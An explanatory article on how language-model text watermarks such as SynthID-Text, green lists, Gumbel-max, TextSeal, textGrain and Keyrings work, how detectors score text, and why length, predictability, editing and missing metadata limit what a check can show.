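# Text Watermarks for Language Models and Their Limits in Detecting AI Writing on the Web

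## What a text watermark is and what a check requires

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but anyone who has the key, a secret number, can use a program to test the text for it. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini models in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies followed in 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began requiring AI companies to make their models' output machine-detectable.

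An editor might want to know whether an AI wrote a 300-word article from an unknown website. A watermark check can sometimes help, but it tests only whether the text contains a particular watermark. Both its usefulness and this limit come from how the watermark is added to the text.

### How a key leaves a pattern

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. About 200 tokens make up 150 English words, so the editor's article is about 400 tokens long. At each position, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 250,000 tokens. A separate step called sampling then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next position.

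Some draws are much less predictable than others. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* illustrates this with two prompts. After "the capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability is on "Berlin", which comes up in 9,997 of 10,000 illustrative draws. When the prompt says that today's weather is cold and needs a second adjective, "gray" and "overcast" fit about equally well, so the draw is close to a coin toss.

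Entropy measures this openness in bits. The standard formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, a token at 99.9% with one alternative at 0.1% gives about 0.01 bits, and a certain token gives zero. Raschka extends the weather remark into a short passage with seven two-way choices, such as a light or a gentle breeze and a cup or a mug of tea. This makes 2⁷ = 128 possible texts, none clearly better than the others.

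The watermark uses that freedom. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Ordinary sampling starts from an arbitrary seed, while watermarked sampling computes a new seed at each position from the secret key and the few tokens just before it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) used the preceding four tokens in its experiments. It introduced SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Gemini uses and that Anthropic adapted for its Claude models.

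Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the effect with the same weather sentence. The model may still choose "overcast" in one place and "grey" in another, and the key never makes it choose an odd word, such as "nubilous", that it would not otherwise have considered. Anthropic compares this to a board game whose players take their rolls from the digits of pi. The game proceeds as it would with dice, but someone who has the list of moves and knows the digits can later work out where the rolls came from.

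A toy version shows how the later test works. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, with equal probability. When two tokens are equally likely to come next, the sampler picks the one with a 1, or picks at random if both have the same number. It therefore picks a 0 only when both tokens have a 0, which happens one time in four, so three quarters of these choices carry a 1. A person writing without the key would pick a 1 about half the time. The model would too at "Berlin", where the sampler has no second token to prefer. Working systems use more elaborate sampling rules, but they also depend on a correlation between key and text, which is how *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) defines a watermark.

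The program that runs the test, called a detector, recomputes the numbers from the text and the key, combines them into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The detector needs the key to recompute the numbers, but it can run without the language model.

A detector produces a false positive when a text without the watermark scores above the threshold by chance, and a false negative when a watermarked text scores below it. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of watermarked texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

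These definitions concern whether a text contains the watermark, not who or what wrote it. If a model that leaves no watermark wrote the editor's article, a detector that finds nothing is correct, but the editor may wrongly conclude that a person wrote it.

### Four things that news reports confuse

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) covers Anthropic's marks under the term "AI detection", which more often refers to software that judges style. The product name SynthID is also ambiguous, because Google DeepMind uses it for its marks in images, audio and video as well as in text. Such terms make it easy to confuse at least four different things, only one of which is the watermark in the words.

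Another is signed metadata, a record of origin attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are also called Content Credentials. Such a record can carry far more detail than a watermark, including the tool that made the file and the time of creation, and a cryptographic signature shows who issued it. But because the record is stored beside the content, it can get lost in an upload, a change of format or a screenshot, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI began attaching these records to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024 and added a watermark in the pixels only in May 2026.

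A visible label, such as an icon or a line stating that AI produced the text, is for human readers, and EU law treats it separately from machine-readable marks. According to the European Commission, providers (the companies that offer AI systems) must make the output detectable by machine, while deployers (the businesses and publishers that use those systems) must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Deployers do not have to disclose such text if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, so an AI-written article can legally appear in the EU without a label.

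Classifiers, such as the well-known Pangram, are programs that guess from style alone whether a text is AI-written. According to Anthropic, the habits they can pick up in AI prose include the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and a fondness for the word "quietly". A classifier needs no key or cooperation from the company behind the model, so it can judge text that was never watermarked. But because it relies on resemblance to AI prose, it can mislabel the work of people who write in a similar style.

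### Why metadata gets lost when text is copied

An image file or a PDF has fields next to its content where a program can store a signed record. Plain text is only a sequence of characters, so it has no such fields. When someone copies text from a PDF into a web form, the copy does not include the record. C2PA's implementation guidance lists text among the formats that do not support embedding and suggests keeping the record in a separate repository. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content asks for at least two layers of marking where one technique is not enough, but accepts a single layer for free-form text because such text "cannot transport metadata".

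One workaround uses Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode includes 256 variation selectors, invisible characters meant to adjust how a neighboring character looks. Because a byte also has 256 possible values, a program can translate a signed record, byte by byte, into these characters, which survive copying and pasting. C2PA's specification now describes how to do this. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background document for the committee that maintains Unicode, object that the scheme violates the standard's rules for these characters. The scheme is also fragile, because any program that deletes invisible characters removes the record without changing the visible text.

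The specification also has two more conventional methods, which put the record in a comment block of a structured text file or in the HTML code of a web page. The software package *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements both, along with the invisible characters. Neither of these two methods helps once someone has copied only the visible paragraphs. Claude's watermark uses no hidden characters, so searching for them cannot show whether it is present.

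### The editor's question and the detector's question

The editor wants to know whether any AI wrote the text, but a watermark detector checks whether a particular provider's model processed it. The two answers can differ because another provider's model may have written the text, or this provider's model may have processed text that a person wrote.

A text can carry the watermark even if a person wrote the original. If someone drafts an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the reporting, argument and structure are the author's own. Axios raises the same worry about communications teams that use Claude to clean up or translate press releases drafted by people. Light proofreading is less likely to leave a detectable watermark, because only the few words Claude changed can carry it. Heavy editing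 falls between these cases, and Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this."

Conversely, a detector can correctly find no watermark in text written entirely by AI, because the model belongs to another company. That company may use a different key or method, or may not mark text at all. The same limit applies to OpenAI's public checking tool for images and audio, which OpenAI says is not designed to detect content from other companies' AI. To get closer to checking for "any AI", the editor would have to query one provider's detector after another. Even if every result were negative, the text could still come from a model that doesn't watermark its output.

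### Conditions for a successful check

For a check to tell the editor something both true and useful, six conditions have to hold.

1. The model that wrote the text belongs to those that leave a watermark. Even within one company this can depend on the model and the date. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* has a table of supported models and warns that text from before a model gained support may carry no detectable mark.

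2. Marking was on when the model wrote the text. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI marks ChatGPT text in the EU, while developers who reach its models through the programming interface have to opt in. Settings matter too. Several older Claude models may not mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, or the cutoffs that exclude unlikely tokens.

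3. The passage is long and varied enough. Each open word choice adds a little evidence, so a longer text allows a more confident verdict. Variety counts because predictable words add almost nothing. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) names essays and theater scripts as good material, and the capital of France or a recited Wordsworth poem as bad. The EU code, as Freshfields summarizes it, requires no watermark on text under 200 tokens. The editor's article, at about 400, is over that line, though not by a wide margin.

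4. The mark survived whatever happened to the text afterwards. Each replaced word removes some evidence. It can also spoil the evidence in the next few words, since the detector needs the preceding tokens to recompute the seed. Translating the finished text into another language replaces nearly everything.

5. The editor can get an answer from the right detector. Only the holder of the key can run the test or let others run it. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and the media. An editor at a news organization could apply, while a private reader with the same question probably could not. The editor also has to guess which provider to ask.

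6. The editor reads the answer for what it is. A detected mark means that a given provider's model probably had a hand in the wording at some point. If the detector finds nothing, a person may have written the article, or any of the other five conditions may have failed, and the result looks the same in every case.

Modest losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four conditions held for 80% of AI-written articles, independently of the others. An editor with every relevant detector would then find a mark in about 41% of those articles (0.8⁴).

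## Marking text while a model generates it

The toy watermark in the previous section used two equally likely tokens. Usually one token is more likely than the other, and ignoring the difference would produce bad text, so a working scheme has to combine the key's numbers with the model's probabilities. To compare the main schemes, suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" a model gives "overcast" an 80% probability and "grey" 20%.

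### Green lists

The most direct approach is to push some tokens up at the expense of others. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, do this with a fresh division of the vocabulary at every position:

1. The program computes the seed by hashing the key and the preceding token, that is, by scrambling them into a random-looking but reproducible number.
2. With the seed, the program sorts the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, for instance of equal size.
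3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. These scores (logits) are the model's raw output, which a standard formula turns into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from the new probabilities.

The text contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 for δ = 2. The weather example has four equally likely cases. If only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 20% to 65%. If only "overcast" is green, the probability of "grey" falls to 3%. In the other two cases both words have the same color, so it stays at 20%. The average of the four is 27%, so across all possible keys the watermark makes the model write "grey" more often.

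Researchers call such a scheme distortionary. When the model chooses between two words, the less likely one gains probability, which is harmless with "grey" but does some harm when the unlikely word is a mistake. After "the capital of Germany is", the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.1% to 0.7% whenever that answer is green and "Berlin" is red. Later variants limit the damage by skipping positions with low entropy, or by adjusting the push to how probable the green tokens already are. *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta by Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), still classes both variants as distortionary because they too shift the probabilities.

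### Gumbel-max sampling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme in 2022 that avoids this shift. The key and the last few tokens give each candidate token *v* a number *R_v* between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If *p_v* is the model's probability for that token, the program writes the token with the largest value of

*R_v*^(1/*p_v*).

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so an unlikely token needs a very large *R_v* to win. In the example, "overcast" has the exponent 1/0.8 = 1.25 and "grey" has 1/0.2 = 5. Suppose the key gives "overcast" 0.50 and "grey" 0.90. Then 0.50^1.25 is about 0.42 and 0.90^5 is about 0.59, so "grey" wins. If the key gave "grey" 0.80 instead, its value would be about 0.33 and "overcast" would win.

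"Grey" wins exactly 20% of the time, matching the model's probability. It wins when its number exceeds the fourth root of the number for "overcast". If the number for "overcast" is *r*, this happens with probability 1 − *r*^(1/4). The average of *r*^(1/4) over all values of *r* from 0 to 1 is 4/5, so "grey" wins one time in five. Each token's chance of winning also equals its model probability for any number of tokens and any probabilities.

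*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a race. Each token runs a lane of length −ln *R_v* at speed *p_v*, and the first to finish becomes the next token. More likely tokens run faster, and tokens with a larger *R_v* have shorter lanes.

The watermark is a tendency for the chosen tokens to have high values of *R*. In text written without the key, *R* averages 0.5. When this rule chooses a token of probability *p*, the token's *R* averages 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.83 for "grey", 0.56 for "overcast", and barely above 0.5 for a near-certain word like "Berlin".

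### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri and colleagues use a knockout tournament instead. As in the toy version, every token gets a 0 or a 1, but here it gets a separate one for each round. Here is a bracket with three rounds and three plausible words, with made-up scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 1 | 0 | 1 |

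The program first draws eight candidate words according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. For example, it might draw "overcast" five times, "grey" twice and "damp" once. It then pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round advances, and the program breaks ties at random.

- In round 1, "grey" beats "overcast" in two matches, "damp" beats "overcast" in a third, and the last match is between two copies of "overcast".
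- In round 2, "grey" beats "damp". The other match, "grey" against "overcast", is a tie at 1, and the coin toss goes to "overcast".
- In round 3, "overcast" beats "grey" and becomes the next word.

The winner's scores of 0, 1 and 1 average two thirds, while text written without the key would average one half. An obscure word such as "nubilous" would almost never be among the eight candidates.

This method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average because the key is equally likely to favor either draw in a match. Averaged over keys, the winner is a random one of the two draws, and both came from the model's own probabilities. With the 80/20 choice and a single round, "grey" has a probability of 36% when it alone scores 1, 4% when "overcast" alone scores 1, and 20% in the two cases where the words score the same. The average is 20%, compared with 27% under the green list.

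This works only with two competitors per match. If two copies of "overcast" met one "grey" in a three-way match, "grey" would win 5 times in 12 instead of 1 time in 3, so the rarer word would become more likely, as it does under a green list. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an alternative setting, which strengthens the watermark but lowers quality somewhat.

Their experiments generally use 30 rounds. Actually running a 30-round bracket would require more than a billion candidates, but software can get the same result by recalculating the token probabilities once per round. Each round uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less and less to the watermark.

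### What "distortion-free" covers

Gumbel-max sampling and the two-player tournament are both distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several levels of distortion-freeness because earlier papers had used the term to mean different things.

The weakest level guarantees only that each token, taken by itself, has the right probability. When the same few tokens occur twice in an answer, the key produces the same numbers both times. This makes the sampler more likely to repeat its earlier choice, so the two choices are no longer independent. With Gumbel-max sampling, the model can end up repeating the same phrase over and over.

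The next level keeps the probability of a whole answer unchanged. The program lists the contexts it has already used and samples without the watermark whenever one recurs. Sander, Chang and colleagues left this step out of their main experiments because, they argued, repeats of three tokens are rare. In a follow-up, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured repeats in reasoning traces of up to 2,048 tokens. They found that 16% of positions repeated an earlier context on general questions and 34% on programming problems, so the step probably matters for models that reason at length.

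An even stronger level would cover many answers together, including several answers to the same prompt, but it would make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation. Dathathri and colleagues chose the middle level for SynthID-Text and accepted that answers to the same prompt would vary less.

### Why a key reduces variety

The problem is most extreme with Gumbel-max sampling. Once the prompt, key and model are fixed, the output is no longer random, so a user who presses "retry" gets the same answer word for word. SynthID-Text allows some variation because it draws new candidates each time, but the key still biases every answer in the same direction.

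*AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) reports a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model and asked five times for a description of a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened almost identically, with a heart that still "sings" or "dances" at the memory. Without the watermark, three of the answers opened in different ways. Five answers to one prompt are weak evidence, but the similarity is consistent with how the method works. The effect should be strongest at the start, where all the answers share the same preceding tokens.

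Watermarking inevitably reduces variety, because the detector looks for a dependence between words and key, and that dependence removes some of the randomness that would otherwise make answers differ. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues prove that in distortion-free schemes, the evidence a token adds, measured in the same units as entropy, cannot exceed the entropy that the key removes from that token. A designer can choose how much variety to give up and can try to turn all of that loss into evidence. Three companies published different ways of doing this in 2026.

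#### TextSeal: two keys

Meta's TextSeal uses Gumbel-max sampling with two secret keys and chooses between them at random for every token. By default, it uses the first key for 90% of tokens. Where the two keys would produce different tokens, the output can vary. A more even split makes the output more varied but weakens the watermark.

A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy. Half the time both keys pick the same word, and the output is fixed. When they pick different words, the split is 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. On average 0.23 bits remain, so the keys remove about 77% of the original entropy.

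The weakness is on the detector's side. It cannot tell which key produced a given token, so it has to average the scores from both, and one of the two is pure noise. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues calculate that with an even split this lowers the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of √2. Their TextSeal2 merges the two keys into a single set of numbers and gets its variety from fresh noise, using a formula from a scheme called AutoMark:

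*R̃* = Φ(*ρ* Φ⁻¹(*R*) + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts the keyed number *R* into a value on the standard bell curve, *η* is a fresh random value from the same curve, and Φ converts their mixture back into a number between 0 and 1. The weights give this final number the same distribution as *R*, so the Gumbel-max rule still preserves the model's probabilities. The final number depends only on the key when *ρ* = 1 and not at all on the key when *ρ* = 0. Setting *ρ* to about 0.64, 0.81 or 0.93 removes roughly 30%, 50% or 70% of a token's entropy, respectively.

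#### textGrain: an entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain starts from the share of entropy to be removed. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained the idea with another sentence about the weather in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview for the newspaper *China Science Daily* (樊, 2026). The model gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but any particular key changes the probabilities, so Li argues that one must control how much freedom remains.

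A 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits of entropy and an even choice has 1 bit, so the key in this example has used 12% of the entropy. Gumbel-max sampling would have used all of it. OpenAI sets the permitted share, β, in advance.

The method works on a table, which for Li's example could look like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "warm" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "cold" | 15% | 35% | 50% |
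| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The key and the preceding tokens select a column, and the program uses ordinary randomness to draw a word in proportion to the entries in that column. Column 1 gives "warm" 70% and column 2 gives it 30%. The result is distortion-free because each column is equally likely and the row totals equal the model's probabilities.

In the full method, the key also sorts the vocabulary into blocks, which become the rows, and assigns a random number to every cell. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how the program moves as much probability as it can into the cells with high numbers, subject to the fixed totals and the budget. This is a version of optimal transport, a mathematical method for allocating goods between sources and destinations. A bigger budget allows a more uneven table, which makes the watermark stronger.

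Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also prove that, after heavy editing, textGrain text is harder to detect than text marked by Gumbel-max sampling, at least when the number of columns is fixed. They attribute this to the columns, not the budget itself, because they can construct another distortion-free scheme that removes the same entropy and is still detectable where textGrain is not.

#### Keyrings: a hidden set of keys for each request

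Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, also builds on Gumbel-max sampling. Mistral holds a set of keyrings, each with several keys, and the program secretly draws one keyring for each request. A user who repeats a prompt will therefore probably get a different keyring and a different answer. Mistral tested between 1 and 64 keyrings. With 64, a second request has a 1 in 64 chance of drawing the same keyring.

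TextSeal varies the key within an answer, while Keyrings varies it between answers. Mistral can optionally add the same kind of fresh noise as TextSeal2, making the output more varied but the watermark slightly harder to detect. Mistral has also used the proof language Lean to check the proofs of the method's guarantees by computer.

It is hard to say which of the three loses least. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that, at equal variety, TextSeal2 and textGrain were about equally detectable, and which came out ahead depended on the model. Mistral found that Keyrings did better than both. In each company's tests, its own method came first or about level with the best. Meta also had to rebuild textGrain from its description because OpenAI had not published the code.

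### Tests of quality

In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues watermarked some of the responses Google's Gemini gave users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for ordinary responses. Across nearly 20 million responses, they found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, raters who saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side judged them equal in quality.

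The live test's strengths are its size and its setting in ordinary use, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure. They would show if answers had become noticeably worse, but probably not if the adjectives had become slightly duller. Because people rate one response at a time, the ratings could not show whether responses had become more alike.

Meta ran a smaller test that examined the answers more closely. Sander, Chang and colleagues produced 6,000 pairs of answers to questions, 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three judges, all with native-level fluency and postgraduate education, compared each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. They could prefer either answer or call both equally good or equally bad, and the majority vote determined the result.

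| Language | Watermarked preferred | Unwatermarked preferred | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 |
| All | 643 | 620 | 4,737 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. That alone does not prove equality, so the team also tested whether it could rule out a gap of 5 percentage points in either direction. It could for all languages combined and for four of the five individually, but the result for Arabic narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers who compare single answers to factual questions evidently see no difference, although such questions leave less room for differences in style than a short story would.

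In a related comparison, however, a reasoning model used an average of 240 tokens to think before answering with the watermark and 207 without it. Sander, Chang and colleagues suspect chance, but the increase appears in all five languages, from about 5% in Japanese to 28% in Arabic and Hindi, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. If the whole run used the same two keys, those particular keys could also be responsible, since a distortion-free scheme is guaranteed to preserve the model's output distribution only on average over keys.

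Results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are similar. On 12 of them, covering mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense, Meta's test model averaged 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At a higher temperature, which strengthens the watermark, the averages were 69.1% and 69.3%. The exception was code, where the score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one.

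The extra failures were programs that used a type annotation without importing it. When the team repeated some of the benchmarks with other keys and seeds, the differences were no larger than the variation from changing the key and seed alone. It would still be useful to know whether one fixed key can make a model repeatedly omit the same line.

The other companies give less detail. According to 樊, OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss for its Astra model on several benchmarks. Mistral found no significant difference in quality or in tests where a model works as an agent.

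### The cost in time

A watermark adds no tokens, so its only direct overhead is the extra computation each time the model draws a token. On the same graphics processor, Sander, Chang and colleagues measured this at about 0.07 milliseconds per token for TextSeal and 0.24 for SynthID-Text with ten rounds. Computing the probabilities took far longer, from 21 milliseconds per token for the smallest model they tried to 62 for the largest, so TextSeal slowed generation by at most 0.3% and SynthID-Text by at most 1.1%.

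textGrain has to solve its table anew for every token. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues needed 1 to 3 milliseconds for this in their reconstruction and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down version. OpenAI's own code may well be faster.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, poses a bigger difficulty. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those that pass. When the large model rejects a token, it draws a replacement from a different set of probabilities, and that replacement must still carry the watermark. In Meta's experiments, these tokens, which end each round of drafting, made up more than a third of the text.

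A designer can keep the full speed and settle for a weaker mark on the replacements, or protect the mark and accept fewer drafts. Dathathri and colleagues give an algorithm for each option. textGrain's procedure protects the mark, and in Meta's reconstruction it produced 5% fewer tokens per round. TextSeal2 avoids most of this trade-off by continuing the drafting race from where it stopped. The unused part of each lane is as random as a fresh lane, so the replacement can use the same keys without biasing the output.

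### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Many writers objected when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. John Gruber made the best-known complaint in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), calling it "unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice an iota of clarity" or other qualities of prose to hide clues about the text's origin. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* quotes the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, who accused Anthropic of declaring "words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

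Both are based on the idea that "overcast" and "grey" differ in sound and shade of meaning, so a program that chooses between them to create a hidden pattern must sometimes choose the worse one.

The complaint is valid for green lists, which change how often the model writes each word for reasons unrelated to the sentence. It is weaker against distortion-free schemes. Even without a watermark, the model uses a random number unrelated to sound or meaning to choose between "overcast" and "grey", and the watermark only changes where that number comes from.

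Daniel Jalkut argues in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that the watermark acts while the model is choosing words, so there is no finished writing for it to spoil. He adds that reversing the digits of every number from a random number generator would leave the output just as random. Raschka likewise compares the effect on the user to fixing a random seed. Gruber replied that he hoped this was true but thought it "highly unlikely".

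For a single answer, both the mathematics and the tests support Jalkut. If the keyed numbers are as good as random and the program handles repeated contexts, no reader without the key can tell a watermarked answer from an ordinary one, so the watermark can hardly make the answer worse. Jarvis could still object to letting chance choose words at all, but that objection applies equally to text without a watermark.

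The reply covers only single answers. Keyvan points to the supplement of the SynthID-Text paper, which acknowledges that watermarked answers to the same prompt resemble one another more, and that this could hurt a system that generates many answers and keeps the best. Someone who keeps pressing "retry" to get a better ending to a sentence is doing much the same by hand. People also ask a model the same question several times and trust the most common answer, and a shared key makes those answers less independent than they look. Keyvan found no test of this with human readers in the paper, and Meta's judges also compared only one answer with another.

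The new schemes reduce this problem by design, though more variety still weakens the watermark. The results for TextSeal, textGrain and Keyrings do not necessarily apply to Claude, whose watermark is based on SynthID-Text.

Distortion-freeness is an average over all possible keys, but a provider's users get text from only the one key, or the few keys, that it uses. This hardly matters in a long and varied text, because nearly every new context brings new numbers and the key's effects average out. It may matter more when a single early token determines what follows, such as whether the model complies with a request or refuses it. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, which Hale (2026) reported on in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, tested six models and found that SynthID-Text can change whether a model follows its guardrails. The effects depended on the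 model and the key, and could cancel out in an average score.

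## Setting the detection threshold: length, predictable text and false alarms

The words of a watermarked text tend to have high keyed numbers, but any text can have high numbers by chance. A detector therefore needs a threshold that most watermarked texts reach and other texts rarely do. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how long the text is and how much choice the model had in writing it.

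### The score

The calculation is easiest to follow for Gumbel-max sampling. For each token in the text, the detector recomputes the keyed number *R_t* and adds up

*S* = −Σ ln(1 − *R_t*).

An *R* of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6, so values close to 1 raise it most. In text written without the key, *R* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a token adds 1 on average. The score of *T* such tokens follows a Gamma(*T*, 1) distribution, with a mean of *T* and a standard deviation of √*T*. The detector can use this distribution to calculate a p-value, the probability that a text without the watermark would score at least as high as the text being tested.

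Texts of 200 tokens without the watermark have a mean score of 200, and 1% of them score above about 234, so setting the threshold there gives a false positive rate of 1%.

The watermark raises the average score by an amount that depends on the text's entropy. Sander, Chang and colleagues give a lower bound for the average score of a watermarked text of *T* + (π²/6 − 1)*H*, or about *T* + 0.645*H*, where *H* is the text's total entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The 80/20 choice between "overcast" and "grey" has 0.5 nats, and a 98/2 choice has about 0.1.

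At 0.5 nats of entropy per token, a 200-token text has 100 nats, and the bound is about 264. Only about one unwatermarked text in 60,000 scores that high. At 0.1 nats per token, the bound is about 213, which is below the threshold, and nearly one unwatermarked text in five scores at least 213 by chance.

Individual texts vary around these averages. About 99% of watermarked 200-token texts would pass the threshold of 234 if every token were an 80/20 choice, but only about 13% would if every token were a 98/2 choice.

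A stricter threshold of about 247 lowers the false positive rate to 0.1%, but the detection rates fall to about 96% and 3%. A provider may still prefer it, because even a low false positive rate per text produces many false alarms over large volumes. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2024, according to The Decoder (2024).

The green-list test is simpler because it only counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each position, 200 tokens of ordinary text contain 100 green ones on average, and the chance of 117 or more is about 1%. Suppose the watermark favors green words with δ = 2 and the model chooses between two words at each position. If their original probabilities were 80% and 20%, 200 tokens would include about 131 green ones on average. At 98% and 2%, the average would be about 106, which is below 117, so this test would also usually miss watermarks in very predictable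 text.

OpenAI's textGrain uses almost the same score as Gumbel-max. As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe it, the detector finds the table cell for the key and the chosen word, converts the cell's random number to a value between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − value) over the text.

### Why length matters

Every additional token adds to the watermark's signal, but it also adds noise. The signal grows in proportion to the length, while the noise grows only with its square root. This table gives the thresholds for several lengths, together with the lower bound on the average score of watermarked text:

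| Tokens | 1% threshold | 0.1% threshold | Bound at 0.5 nats per token | Bound at 0.1 nats per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 68 | 75 | 66 | 53 |
| 200 | 234 | 247 | 264 | 213 |
| 400 | 448 | 465 | 529 | 426 |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 1,101 | 1,322 | 1,064 |

A 50-token paragraph has to score 36% above the unwatermarked average to be flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the editor's 400-token article has to score only 12% above it. With 0.5 nats of entropy per token, the bound reaches the 1% threshold after about 60 tokens. With 0.1 nats, it takes about 1,350 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words. Cutting the entropy to a fifth multiplies the required length by more than twenty, because that length grows with the inverse square of the signal per token.

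This is why a general minimum length is only a rough guide. A chatty 150-word product review could be easier to check than a 600-word list of sports results.

### Predictable text

Mathematics, code and factual statements have long stretches where only one token fits. The next line of a derivation follows from the last, a program must follow the language's syntax, and a date or surname is either right or wrong. Such tokens, like "Berlin" in the earlier example, add noise to the score but almost no signal.

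Most texts mix predictable wording with freer choices. The name of a river is fixed, but the sentence around it can take many forms. According to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026), Anthropic says Claude's watermark is weak in short passages, factual writing and code, though in code it can still attach to arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

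Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that settings tuned on English text do not carry over directly to Chinese and that the entropy budget would need retuning.

Predictability affects some watermarks more than others. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's proofs cover both unedited and heavily edited text as it gets longer and more predictable. Let Δ be the probability that the next token is not the model's top choice. Gumbel-max text of *n* tokens remains detectable as long as Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*. textGrain, with a fixed number of columns, needs Δ to shrink more slowly than 1/√*n*. For 400 tokens, 1/*n* is 0.25% and 1/√*n* is 5%. The proofs concern very long texts and ignore constant factors, so these figures are not cutoffs, but the gap suggests that predictable text, such as a mathematical proof, hurts detection more with textGrain than with Gumbel-max.

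But Gumbel-max needs a better test than the plain sum to benefit from this advantage, because the plain sum also fails once Δ shrinks faster than 1/√*n*. When the model writes a word to which it gave a very low probability, that word's *R* is usually extremely close to 1. A few such words can be strong evidence, but they have little effect on a plain sum that includes hundreds of ordinary scores.

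Another remedy is to give predictable tokens less weight. Sander, Chang and colleagues run a language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position, then weight each token's score, from 0.1 for the most predictable to 1 for the least. Without weighting, the median p-value of their watermarked texts was about 1 in 60,000. Weights based on a small, compressed model's estimates lowered it to about 1 in 1.6 million, and weights from the 27-billion-parameter model that had written the texts lowered it to about 1 in 160 million.

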